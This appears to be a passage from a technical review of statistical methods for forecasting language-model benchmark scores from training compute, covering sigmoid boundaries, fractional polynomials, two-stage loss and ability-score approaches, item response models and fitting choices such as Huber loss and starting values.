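The thousands of models also cover few distinct levels of compute. All models derived from one base model have the same pre-training compute, and only 9 to 18 base models had at least ten derived models in any one period. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version alone accounts for 633 entries. The data therefore contain much more information about how widely scores vary at one level of compute than about the shape of the curve between levels.

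A calibration error of 2.21% is also less reassuring than it looks. Only 2% of models should be above the curve, so a curve that is too high can produce an error of at most two percentage points. The average error is larger than that, so in some intervals too many of the newer models are above the old curve.

### The advancing boundary in mathematics

Most of these misses were in mathematics. The table shows the sigmoid's estimate for each benchmark at 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, with all periods combined, and how well the curves fitted to one period predicted results in the next.

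| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Result in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some early misses |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 53.9% | Boundary advanced |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

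On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models on or below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. In maths, too many newer models were above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison.

Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most tasks the old boundary still lay above the best new scores. This is a fairly lenient test, because a curve that is much too high would also pass. The main exceptions were again in maths, where the boundary rose mostly among high-compute models, with little sign of a general improvement at lower compute.

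A separate analysis used parameter count and release date instead of compute. The estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This is consistent with the result for low-compute models, because developers can use more compute to train a model of the same size on far more tokens. The estimates suggest that small models improved much more in maths than on tests of broad knowledge.

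Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the subjects. Base models scored close to the upper edge of post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, but well below it on maths and instruction-following. Base models also more often scored worse than those trained with less compute, while the upper edge rose much more consistently. A rising curve is therefore easier to defend for the upper edge than for individual base models.

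Some scores don't rise with compute, even after post-training. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the benchmarks to three components that together explained about 95% of the variation, only the first clearly increased with compute. In a smaller collection that included closed frontier models, GPQA scores rose with compute, and the sigmoid and I-spline gave similar curves, but scores on MATH Level 5 and practice problems for a maths competition showed no such trend. On the older version of the leaderboard, several benchmarks were so close to saturation by the third period that extra compute brought little or no gain.

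Leaked test questions could also make a boundary appear to advance. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on two maths tests, AIME 2025 and the older MATH-500. If both scores follow logistic curves against compute, their log-odds should be linearly related. Models released after AIME 2025 became public did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, 90 models), but this does not rule out modest leakage.

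They also tested whether fewer evaluations would be enough to estimate the boundaries. Their method starts with models at both ends of the compute range and near the sigmoid's midpoint, then adds the models that most reduce the curve's uncertainty relative to their size. About 20% of the full evaluation budget, measured by parameter count, gave nearly the same boundaries, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

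Zhang and colleagues compared each leaderboard period with the next only over the compute range that both share, to avoid extrapolating. The results therefore measure how well a curve transfers to later models within the fitted compute range. They do not test predictions for models larger than any in the fit, where the sigmoid can keep rising towards its estimated ceiling while the I-spline stays at the last level it reached.

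## Fractional polynomials

Fractional polynomials are a family of formulas that medical statisticians use when a quadratic or cubic fits badly. Each one covers the whole compute range with a single formula, so a model at one end can affect the curve at the other end more than it would with a spline. Fractional polynomials are simple to fit and can take many shapes, but they suit training compute less well than ages or blood measurements.

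### Quadratic and cubic terms

The simplest way to let a straight line bend is to add a squared term:

y = a + bz + cz²

The slope, b + 2cz, changes by 2c with each tenfold increase in compute. It reaches zero at z = −b/(2c), the curve's turning point. Every quadratic has one turning point, while a cubic has two or none.

On the eight invented scores, the quadratic accounts for 98.7% of the variation. Its turning point is a minimum at z = 19.4, well below the smallest model, so the curve rises throughout the data. The cubic accounts for 99.9% and comes within 1.3 points of every score, as the four-knot spline did. At z = 25 it predicts 92.2%, less than a point from the true value. But the cubic has turning points at z = 21.2 and z = 25.2, and after the second it falls to 82% at z = 26 and 35% at z = 27, while the true score stays near 95%.

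Adding a squared or cubed term can still be a useful check on whether a straight line fits, and researchers have used both terms this way on the persuasion data discussed later. But polynomials have well-known problems as curves to report. Royston and Altman (1994), in *Regression Using Fractional Polynomials of Continuous Covariates*, objected that low-order polynomials offer few shapes and high-order ones may fit poorly at the extremes of the data. The manual for Stata's *fp* command also warns of artificial waves.

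### A short list of powers

Royston and Altman's alternative uses one or two powers of the predictor x:

y = β₀ + β₁x^p

y = β₀ + β₁x^p + β₂x^q

The powers come from a fixed list: −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A power of 0 stands for ln x. If p and q are equal, the second term becomes x^p ln x, because otherwise the two terms would be identical. This gives 8 one-term models and 36 two-term models (28 with different powers and 8 with a repeated power). A computer can fit all 44 by least squares almost instantly. The 44 models include the straight line (power 1) and the quadratic (powers 1 and 2).

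A one-term curve always rises or always falls, and it bends in only one direction. A two-term curve can have one turning point, or a stretch that looks like part of an S. But no curve in the standard family levels off at both ends, according to the University of Freiburg's *Fractional Polynomials* website. An extension adds S-shaped curves by converting each value of x into its approximate cumulative distribution, roughly the share of observations below it. If x is training compute, the shape of the curve would then depend on which models are in the dataset.

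### Choosing among the 44

The best two-term curve will almost always fit more closely than the best one-term curve, even if the extra term only follows noise. The usual selection procedure, a closed test, therefore starts from the best two-term curve and keeps it only if it beats each simpler option:

1. Compare it with a constant. If the improvement is not significant, conclude that x has no detectable effect.
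2. Compare it with a straight line. If the improvement is not significant, use the line.
3. Compare it with the best one-term curve. Use the two-term curve if the improvement is significant, and the one-term curve otherwise.

Each comparison uses the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood. A two-term curve counts as having four parameters besides the constant, since fitting it involves choosing two powers as well as two coefficients. At the 5% level, the deviance must therefore fall by at least 9.49 in the first step, 7.81 in the second and 5.99 in the third. The sequence keeps the overall chance of a false positive close to 5%.

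The selected curve can depend on the maximum number of terms the analyst allows. *Model selection for univariable fractional polynomials* (Royston, 2017) fitted the level of an antibody in the blood of 298 children against their age. The test selected powers −2 and 2 when up to two terms were allowed, but a plain logarithm when up to three or four were allowed. The additional terms hardly improved the fit but made the test less sensitive, so the p-value for the comparison with a one-term curve rose from 0.020 with two terms to 0.092 with three and 0.149 with four.

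### Raw compute and the missing exponents

If x is raw compute C, power 0 gives β₀ + β₁ ln C, which is the log-linear form. Using power 0 twice adds a squared logarithm, which gives the quadratic in z. A negative power gives a power law with floor β₀.

The standard list has no exponent between 0 and −0.5, but the compute exponents of both scaling laws given earlier lie in that range (−0.050 for Kaplan and colleagues and −0.154 for Hoffmann and colleagues).

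This gap matters for forecasts. Suppose we have measured the earlier loss curve, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of −0.15, only at z = 21 and z = 22. At z = 25, the true loss is 1.90. The power-0 curve through the two measured points predicts 1.57, which is below the floor. The power −0.5 curve through the same points predicts 2.16, because it has almost stopped falling. Halfway between the two measurements, both curves are within 0.03 of the true loss.

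Software usually lets the analyst add powers such as −0.05 and −0.15, but then it makes more sense to estimate the exponent directly, as scaling research normally does. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, fits a straight line on log-log axes.

A literature search found no published study that fits fractional polynomials to AI capability or risk data. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which applies scaling laws to insurance pricing, calls a power law plus a floor the "standard" form.

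The gap also affects test scores. For the invented scores on raw compute, the best power on the list is 0, which is the straight line in z and has an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.965. The neighbouring powers, −0.5 and 0.5, give only 0.62 and 0.84. A freely estimated exponent of 0.11 would give 0.984.

The closed test also defaults to a straight line, which is unsuitable for raw compute. It would mean that every extra FLOP adds the same amount to the score, whether the model has used 10²¹ FLOP or 10²⁴. An analyst would need to make the logarithm the default instead.

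### The arbitrary origin of log compute

Using z as the predictor avoids these problems but makes the curve depend on the unit of compute. Raw compute has a natural zero, so changing its unit only rescales the coefficients. On a logarithmic axis, changing the unit adds a constant to every value, and raising the shifted values to a power gives a different curve.

For example, with compute in single FLOP, z runs from 21 to 24.5 across the invented models, and z² grows by only 36%. Measuring compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP replaces z with x = z − 20, which runs from 1 to 4.5, and x² grows about 20-fold. In units of 10²² FLOP, x becomes z − 22, which is zero or negative for the smallest models, so some of the powers are undefined. Stata's manual suggests shifting and rescaling such a variable before fitting, but nothing about AI training determines how large the shift should be.

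The table shows the fit of each one-term model to the invented scores with x = z − 20.

| Power | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.951 |

Power 2 fits best, with the equation

score = 22.6 + 3.40(z − 20)²

Its largest error is 4.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the straight line. With x = z, however, the best power is 3 (R² = 0.976), and all eight powers do similarly well because each is nearly straight between 21 and 24.5. The choice of power 2 therefore depends partly on subtracting 20.

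The power-2 curve also keeps getting steeper at high compute, where the true curve flattens. At z = 24.5, the power-2 curve rises by 31 points per decade and the true curve by 11. The power-2 curve passes 100% at about z = 24.8, and at 10²⁶ FLOP it predicts an impossible 145%.

The closed test gives different results on these scores depending on whether it uses large-sample thresholds or an F-test. The sum of squared residuals is 133 for the straight line, 52 for power 2 and 20 for the best two-term curves, where powers (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) are practically tied. The deviance falls by 15.2 from the line to the two-term curve and by 7.7 from power 2 to the two-term curve. Both drops exceed the large-sample thresholds, so the test selects two terms. For ordinary regression, Stata instead uses an F-test, which allows for estimating the noise from few points. With eight scores and five fitted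 constants, the F-test comparing the two-term curve with the line has a p-value of 0.09, so the procedure stops there and keeps the line.

### Influential points and small samples

Medical statisticians have studied how easily a few observations can change the selected curve. Sauerbrei, Kipruto and Balmford (2022), in *Effects of Influential Points and Sample Size on the Selection and Replicability*, used simulated data modelled on a breast cancer study, so they knew the true curves. One variable had a true power of −0.2, which falls in the same gap between candidate powers as the scaling exponents.

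In a sample of 250, the test selected powers 0 and 3 for this variable. That result depended on three observations, and when any one of them was removed, the test selected a one-term curve instead. With all three removed, it selected a power of −0.5, and the fitted curve was closer to the true one. The original two-term curve had followed the true curve closely until the data became sparse at high values, where a single extreme observation pulled it away. On a compute plot, the largest model is often such an observation.

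Checking one point at a time can miss this kind of problem. For another variable, removing one observation made the test switch from one term to two, but removing a second made it switch back. Sauerbrei and colleagues therefore tried all 31,125 pairs. Eight models form only 28 pairs, so the check is easy. In the invented example, leaving out the two largest models changes the best one-term power from 2 to 3.

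The selection procedure can also miss a real curve when the sample is small. One variable in the simulation had a true two-term effect. When Sauerbrei and colleagues selected a model from all ten predictors together, the procedure dropped this variable at a sample size of 125, fitted a straight line at 250, and found a curve close to the truth only at 500. They suggest that about 50 or more observations per variable may be enough for a suitable model. Capability plots rarely include that many AI models, so a straight-line fit is weak evidence that the true relationship is straight, as it is with a GAM.

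Standard confidence intervals add to the problem because they treat the powers as known in advance, although they were selected using the data. A Bayesian version instead assigns probabilities to the possible curves. In simulations, Hubin, Heinze and De Bin (2023, *Fractional Polynomials Models as Special Cases of Bayesian Generalized Nonlinear Models*) found it about as good as the classical procedure at finding the true curve and making predictions. Its advantage is that it accounts for uncertainty more coherently.

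Skewed errors, such as those from a few models that score far below the trend, make the least-squares coefficients less precise. *Efficient frequentist fractional polynomials for skewed dose—response and survival data* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a different way to estimate them. The method reduced the variance of the slopes by 10–20% when errors were mildly skewed and by up to about 60% when they had a heavy tail. It fits the same set of curve shapes, so it can't add a ceiling that those shapes lack.

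### Comparison with restricted cubic splines

Sauerbrei and colleagues consider fractional polynomials more stable than splines, which can follow local features but are also more likely to follow noise. In a fractional polynomial, however, every point affects the whole curve, so a sharp bend at one level of compute can distort the fit elsewhere.

*A dose-effect network meta-analysis model with application in antidepressants* (Hamza, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that gives reason not to rely on that stability. Zhang, Jia, Yu and Xu (2018) combined studies of sleep duration and the risk of death and tried several curve shapes. Restricted cubic splines performed well, but fractional polynomials gave unreasonable values at five and six hours of sleep. These are ordinary amounts of sleep, so distant extrapolation does not explain the failure.

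Hamza and colleagues chose splines for their analysis of 21 antidepressants, partly because the benefit of many drugs levels off at higher doses and a spline can have knots where a change is likely. They note that few studies have systematically compared the two methods on dose-response data. The sleep result is a single case and doesn't show that splines are generally better. For training compute, the stronger objections to fractional polynomials are the missing exponents on the raw scale and the arbitrary origin on the logarithmic scale.

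## Going through loss or a latent ability score

All the forms described so far predict the test score directly from training compute. A two-stage form first predicts an intermediate quantity, such as the model's loss or a general ability score, and then converts it into a test score. The intermediate quantity often changes steadily with compute even while test scores stay near chance, so small models can still provide useful information. However, the conversion requires fitting a second curve, which has its own errors.

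### From compute to task loss to accuracy

Bhagia and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2024. They trained a small ladder of models and used it to forecast a larger model's scores on multiple-choice tests. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 3, according to Krajewski and colleagues. The method uses two equations, given here in this reference's notation from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*:

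L = E + AC^(−α)

score = f + s / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss. The first equation is the power law with a floor. The second is a logistic curve in loss, where f is the floor of the score, s is the distance from that floor to the ceiling, k is the steepness and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two.

The loss in these equations is usually task loss, which is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. Task loss can therefore fall while the model still picks the wrong option every time.

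The second equation doesn't include compute, so models whose compute is unknown can help to fit it if their loss can be measured. Truong and colleagues fit the first equation only to finished models, because the learning-rate schedule makes the effective compute of a partly trained model hard to estimate.

Together the equations have seven constants, but the curve of score against compute depends on only five quantities: f, s, α, kA and k(E − L₀). Test scores alone therefore can't determine all seven constants.

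### How an error in loss grows

The earlier loss example shows how much error the first stage can introduce. In that example, a power law with no floor almost matched the true curve between z = 21 and z = 22, although the true curve had a floor of 1.7. Suppose we know the conversion from loss to score exactly, with f = 25, s = 75, k = 15 and L₀ = 2.1.

| z | True loss | Predicted loss | True score (%) | Predicted score (%) | Error in score (points) |
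|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.266 | 2.266 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| 23 | 2.101 | 2.055 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 12.6 |
| 24 | 1.984 | 1.863 | 88.8 | 97.9 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 1.901 | 1.688 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 3.4 |

At z = 23, the predicted loss is only 2.2% too low, about the same as the Chinchilla law's average error on the held-out Farseer runs, but the predicted score is 12.6 points too high. By z = 25, the error in loss is more than four times as large, while the error in the score falls to 3.4 points.

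A small error in loss produces an error in the score roughly equal to the loss error multiplied by the slope of the conversion curve. At its steepest, that slope is ks/4, or 2.8 points for every 0.01 of loss. At z = 25, it is about 0.5 points for every 0.01. Two-stage forecasts are therefore least reliable for models in the middle of the test's range, where the score changes fastest with loss.

In practice, the conversion curve would be uncertain too. Between z = 21 and z = 22, the true score rises only from 25.2% to 30.7%, so scores in this range do little to determine the curve's steepness or midpoint. Truong and colleagues add that the fitted sigmoid is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure.

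The loss floor also affects the highest score the model can reach. As compute grows, loss approaches E and the score approaches

f + s / (1 + exp(k(E − L₀)))

With E = 1.7 this is 99.8%, but with E = 2.0 it would be 86.3%. A short ladder barely constrains E, so the final score may be very uncertain even if the test has no faulty questions.

The choice of intermediate measure seems to matter less. Krajewski and colleagues tried the probability of the correct answer, loss on several collections of text, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Logistic curves based on most of these measures explained over 95% of the variation in accuracy. But for programming tests and open-ended answers, it isn't obvious which measure to use, because many texts can be correct.

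### Ability from principal components

Ruan and colleagues replaced loss with an ability score calculated from ordinary benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis to their 77 models' results on eight benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge, maths and programming. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

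The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly a general ability score, the second emphasised maths and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. The 97% is a little less impressive than it looks, because three components would account for 37.5% even if the eight benchmarks were unrelated and varied equally.

With one component, and θ as the ability score, the two stages are

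θ = uz + v

log-odds of the task score = βθ + a

Each family has its own u and v, while β and a are the same for all families. Substituting the first equation into the second gives each family a logistic curve in z with its own midpoint and steepness, the same shape as an ordinary logistic fit. But the method estimates β and a from all the families together, so for a family with only three to five models, we need to fit only a straight line.

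Suppose one family has θ = z − 22, another has θ = z − 21.4, and models score 50% on a task when θ = 1. The first family reaches 50% at z = 23 and the second at z = 22.4, with a quarter of the compute. Once we know both lines from ordinary benchmarks, we can make this forecast even if nobody has tried the task on the second family.

The first stage relies on the nearly straight lines within model families described earlier. For the second stage, Ruan and colleagues report that a curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. They also predicted several "emergent" abilities using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

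These forecasts were easier than predicting a model's performance before it is trained. GPT-4's compute was not public, and its ability score came from its own benchmark results. The GPT-4 forecast is therefore evidence that benchmarks predict performance on other tasks, but not that compute predicts ability. For an untrained model, any error in the line fitted to its model family would carry through to the final score, as an error in predicted loss does.

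### A common scale for incomplete data

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs, but in the larger collection that Ho and colleagues used, about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Ho and colleagues instead estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty δ and steepness κ for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(θ − δ)))

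With two constants fixed to set the scale, this gives 253 parameters, or one for about every five scores.

Ho and colleagues compared this sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. The typical error was 9.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 9.7 for the line, based on mean squared errors that apparently come from cross-validation. The AIC slightly favours the sigmoid. If it was calculated in the usual way, it implies an error of about 7 points on the scores used for fitting. The two shapes fit almost equally well, but an error of 10 points would be large in a forecast of a single benchmark.

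Some of that error comes from reducing ability to a single number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Forecasts for a developer's next models could therefore be consistently too high or too low on a given benchmark.

The fit estimates these abilities without using training compute, so it doesn't assume a relationship between the two. When Ho and colleagues plotted ability against log compute afterwards, the trend looked roughly straight. The table converts their slopes to units of ability per tenfold increase in compute.

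| Models | Gain in ability per decade |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Average of the three families | 0.39 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.51 |

The pooled slope is about 30% steeper than the family average, probably because it includes gains from better recipes. But each family has only four models, and LLaMA 2's slope falls within the pooled estimate's 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.55, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

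The differences between families matter for forecasts. If a model scores 50% on a test with a steepness of 4, ten times the compute would raise its score to 75% with LLaMA 3.1's slope and to 86% with LLaMA 2's.

The line also moves up as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that among frontier models, ability at fixed compute rose by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5), roughly three-quarters of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. A forecast from compute therefore also needs an assumption about future training methods, and an estimate based on last year's models may already be too low.

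### Modelling individual questions

Truong and colleagues apply the same idea to single questions. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different tests. Each question j has its own difficulty δ_j and steepness κ_j, and ability rises in a straight line with log compute. The predicted score is the average over N questions:

score = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−κ_j(θ − δ_j)))

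Averaging over questions lets the method produce shapes that a single logistic curve can't match. One example is a test where half the questions have their midpoint at z = 22 and the other half at z = 25, all with a steepness of 3 per decade and no guessing.

| z | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 2 | 25 | 48 | 52 | 75 | 98 |

Someone with data up to z = 24 might think the test had a ceiling of about 50%. If results from other developers' stronger models had already shown how hard the remaining questions were, the question-level method would predict the second rise.

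Truong and colleagues tested their method on 6,612 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 mixtures of data. The tests contained 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models trained on five of the mixtures, then estimated the ability of models trained on the other 20 from 50 questions per benchmark.

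The preferred version uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. In simulations of the simplest version, which ignores differences in steepness, two models were enough to estimate the questions' difficulties accurately, compared with at least 64 when using right-or-wrong answers. The simulated probabilities had very little noise and came from the same formula as the fit, so real data may require more than two models.

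The main test was whether curves fitted to smaller models could tell which of two data mixtures would score higher at 1 billion parameters. The results differed between benchmarks:

- On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, the question-level method did about as well as the two-stage loss method when both used the probability of the correct answer.
- On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, it did better than the alternatives.
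- On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend.

Truong and colleagues blame the failures on questions that are too similar in difficulty. On BoolQ the standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. When every question is about equally hard, choosing the right 50 questions can't help much.

These results measure how well the method ranks data mixtures, not how accurately it predicts their scores. A curve could put every pair in the right order and still be 10 points too high throughout.

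The ability estimates carried over between similar tests. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy had a correlation of 0.99 with those from ARC Challenge, and could be used to predict the ARC Challenge curve without new answers from the model. But this requires existing answers from other models to the ARC Challenge questions, and the question difficulties may change if the evaluation uses different prompts.

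### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the intermediate step is often unnecessary. They fit

−ln Q = AC^(−α)

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. This is the Gompertz curve described earlier, and it has only two constants per test. They chose it partly because a simple power law for accuracy would slow down from the start, while scores on tests such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag speed up first.

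OpenAI took a similar approach before releasing GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company fitted a power law to the average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, and extrapolated from models with a thousandth of the compute.

In its main comparison, the Apple team tested the direct law against a broken power law and two two-stage methods, using the fitted and held-out runs described earlier, all with 20 tokens per parameter. Both two-stage methods first predicted the loss on the correct answer. One then used a straight line to predict accuracy from that loss, and the other used a logistic curve.

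| Method | Average error on larger models (points) | Average relative error on larger models | Typical error on fitted models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| Broken power law | 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.7 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% | 2.3 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 4.7 | 6.4% | 1.7 |

The two-stage errors were about three times those of the direct power law. This is good evidence for the direct method on these data, but the comparison is narrow. Krajewski and colleagues describe the figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for both direct methods match averages over only five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison also covers only one team's implementation of the two-stage method.

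Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage methods' larger errors to first-stage mistakes that the second stage amplifies. This probably explains some of the gap. But on average, the two-stage methods also fitted the smaller models less closely than either direct method did, so their curves may have been a worse match for the data.

The case against the broken power law is weaker. Across the 12 tests, the broken law averaged an error of 2.5 points and the direct power law 2.0, and each had the lower error on six tests. The broken law's worst misses were larger, reaching 8.1 points on the school maths problems in GSM8K, where the direct law missed by 5.6. But on LAMBADA the broken law missed by 0.4 points and the direct law by 2.6.

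Krajewski and colleagues also varied the cutoff between fitted and held-out runs from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² FLOP. They counted a forecast as reliable if its average relative error was below 10%, and estimated how much compute the fitted runs needed before a method had a 50% chance of meeting that standard. The direct power law needed the least, the broken law slightly more, and both two-stage methods much more. The amount depended on the test.

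A relative standard is harder to meet when scores are low. With data up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the direct law missed the standard on LBPP, another programming test, with a relative error of 13.4%, although the absolute error was only 1.5 points. The broken law missed it on GSM8K and, narrowly, on TriviaQA.

The direct law in compute applies only at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. To allow for other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues fitted

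−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They held out all the runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, along with those at the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. The average error on these was 1.8 points, or 6.4% in relative terms, compared with 0.9 points on the fitted runs.

### When to use each route

The direct power law is the best choice for a developer with a model ladder, one training recipe and scores clearly above chance. It has the fewest constants and gave the smallest average errors in Krajewski and colleagues' tests. If the token ratio varies, the version with N and D is more suitable.

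If all the models in the ladder score near chance, their scores show almost no trend to which the direct law could be fitted. Their task loss may still be falling, which makes the loss route worth trying. The developer would have to fit the conversion from loss to score on other, stronger models, and assume that the same loss means the same accuracy for its own. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until loss falls below a certain level. This suggests that loss is informative, but the developer can't locate that level using weak models alone.

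Direct laws also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained another set of models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on programming and maths stayed near chance. A latent ability score is therefore more suitable than a single direct law for models from many developers. Principal components work well when nearly every model has a score on every test, while Ho and colleagues' method can handle many missing scores. Both methods need a separate line for each training recipe to predict ability from compute.

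Question-level modelling is most useful when evaluation is expensive and other models have already answered the same questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional method does just as well on benchmarks such as ARC Challenge and MMLU, so estimating every question's difficulty may not be worth the effort if the developer only needs the overall score.

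## Fitting the curve and checking the fit

Two researchers can fit the same functional form to the same set of models and get different curves, because they measure error differently, start the optimiser from different values or leave out different models. Papers often omit these details. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Twenty-three did not describe how they optimised the fit, and 15 did not explain how they counted training compute or parameters.

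### Raw or logarithmic errors

Least squares can minimise errors in the loss itself or in its logarithm. Using the logarithm penalises errors of the same percentage equally. A 1% error is 0.05 at a loss of 5 but 0.02 at a loss of 2, so fitting the raw loss gives more weight to small models, which have the highest losses. Raw errors are the better choice if the noise is about the same size at every level of loss, and logarithmic errors are better if it grows in proportion to the loss.

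Taking logarithms can distort the fit when measurements are close to zero, because a rise in an error rate from 1% to 2% then counts as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. Li and colleagues advise against taking logarithms just to turn a power law into a straight line, though they found the practice very common.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to 217 of Hoffmann's training runs in several ways. The last column below gives αβ/(α + β), the exponent on compute that each fit implies when compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens.

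| Error minimised | E | α | β | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, raw loss | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| Squared, log loss | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.196 |
| Huber | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.181 |

Taking logarithms barely changed the compute exponent. Huber loss, which gives less weight to outliers, lowered it by 9%.

### Squared or Huber loss

Squared error gives a single bad run a lot of influence. If a fault in the test software cut the largest model's score by 20 points in the invented example, the slope of the least-squares line would fall from 18.8 to 15.4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

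Huber loss limits this influence. For a residual r, it is

½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

When a residual is well above the Huber loss threshold δ, doubling the residual roughly doubles the penalty, whereas squared error would quadruple it. Hoffmann and colleagues used δ = 0.001 on the logarithm of the model's loss, so any run more than about 0.1% from the curve is on the linear part of the Huber loss. Their method is therefore closer to minimising absolute errors than squared ones.

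Outliers can still affect the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 245 of Hoffmann's runs from a published graph. Five of them had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. Including them raised β from 0.37 to 0.45 and the implied compute exponent from 0.178 to 0.196, even with Huber loss. The paper's main fit excludes all five.

It is reasonable to exclude a model from the fit for an extreme token ratio, because anyone can check the ratio without looking at the residuals. A large residual alone is a poor reason, since the largest model may be far from the curve because the trend has changed.

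### Weights for unequal precision

A score based on 2,000 questions usually deserves more weight than one based on 100. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared residual by a weight, ideally

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

where sᵢ is the standard error of model i's score and τ is the scatter between models that compute doesn't explain. Leaving out τ can give a few models far too much influence. If two scores have standard errors of 1 and 4 points, the first gets 16 times the weight when τ is zero, but only 1.6 times when τ is 5 points.

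There is usually no need to weight the data points when fitting loss. Czech and colleagues checked real experiments and, in most of them, found no strong evidence that the scatter changed with the compute budget.

### Starting values

Fitting a power law with a floor or a logistic curve usually requires a numerical search, which can stop at constants that fit better than any nearby values but are not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points. Li and colleagues later fitted the data recovered from Hoffmann's graph. Their search from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost where it started, although the full grid found a closer fit.

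Czech and colleagues used simulations with noisy, awkwardly spaced data to test how accurately a fit recovers the exponent that links the best model size to compute. The worst error was 296% with a single random start and 44% with a grid of starts and Hoffmann's log-loss method.

The search is easier if it covers fewer constants. In L = E + AC^(−α), ordinary least squares gives E and A directly once α is fixed, so the computer only has to search over α. This method, called variable projection, reduces the search for the Chinchilla law from five constants to two. Its worst error in the simulations was 34%. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) points out that the method relies on squared errors in the raw loss and does not directly apply to Huber loss on logarithms.

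Fitting a simpler special case of a curve can show that the optimiser failed to find the full curve's best fit. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, fitted two curves to the monthly growth of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. A power law explained 97.4% of the variation. A curve with one extra constant, which allows growth to level off, explained 2.3%. The second curve includes the first as a special case, so its best fit can't be worse, and the optimiser had failed to find it.

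### Models from the same family

Suppose an older model family scores 30%, 40% and 50% at z = 22, 23 and 24, and a newer one scores 65%, 75% and 85% at z = 24, 25 and 26. Within each family, scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A single line fitted to all six models has a slope of 14.5 points per tenfold increase and an R² of 0.94, so it appears to fit well even though it overstates the gain within each family.

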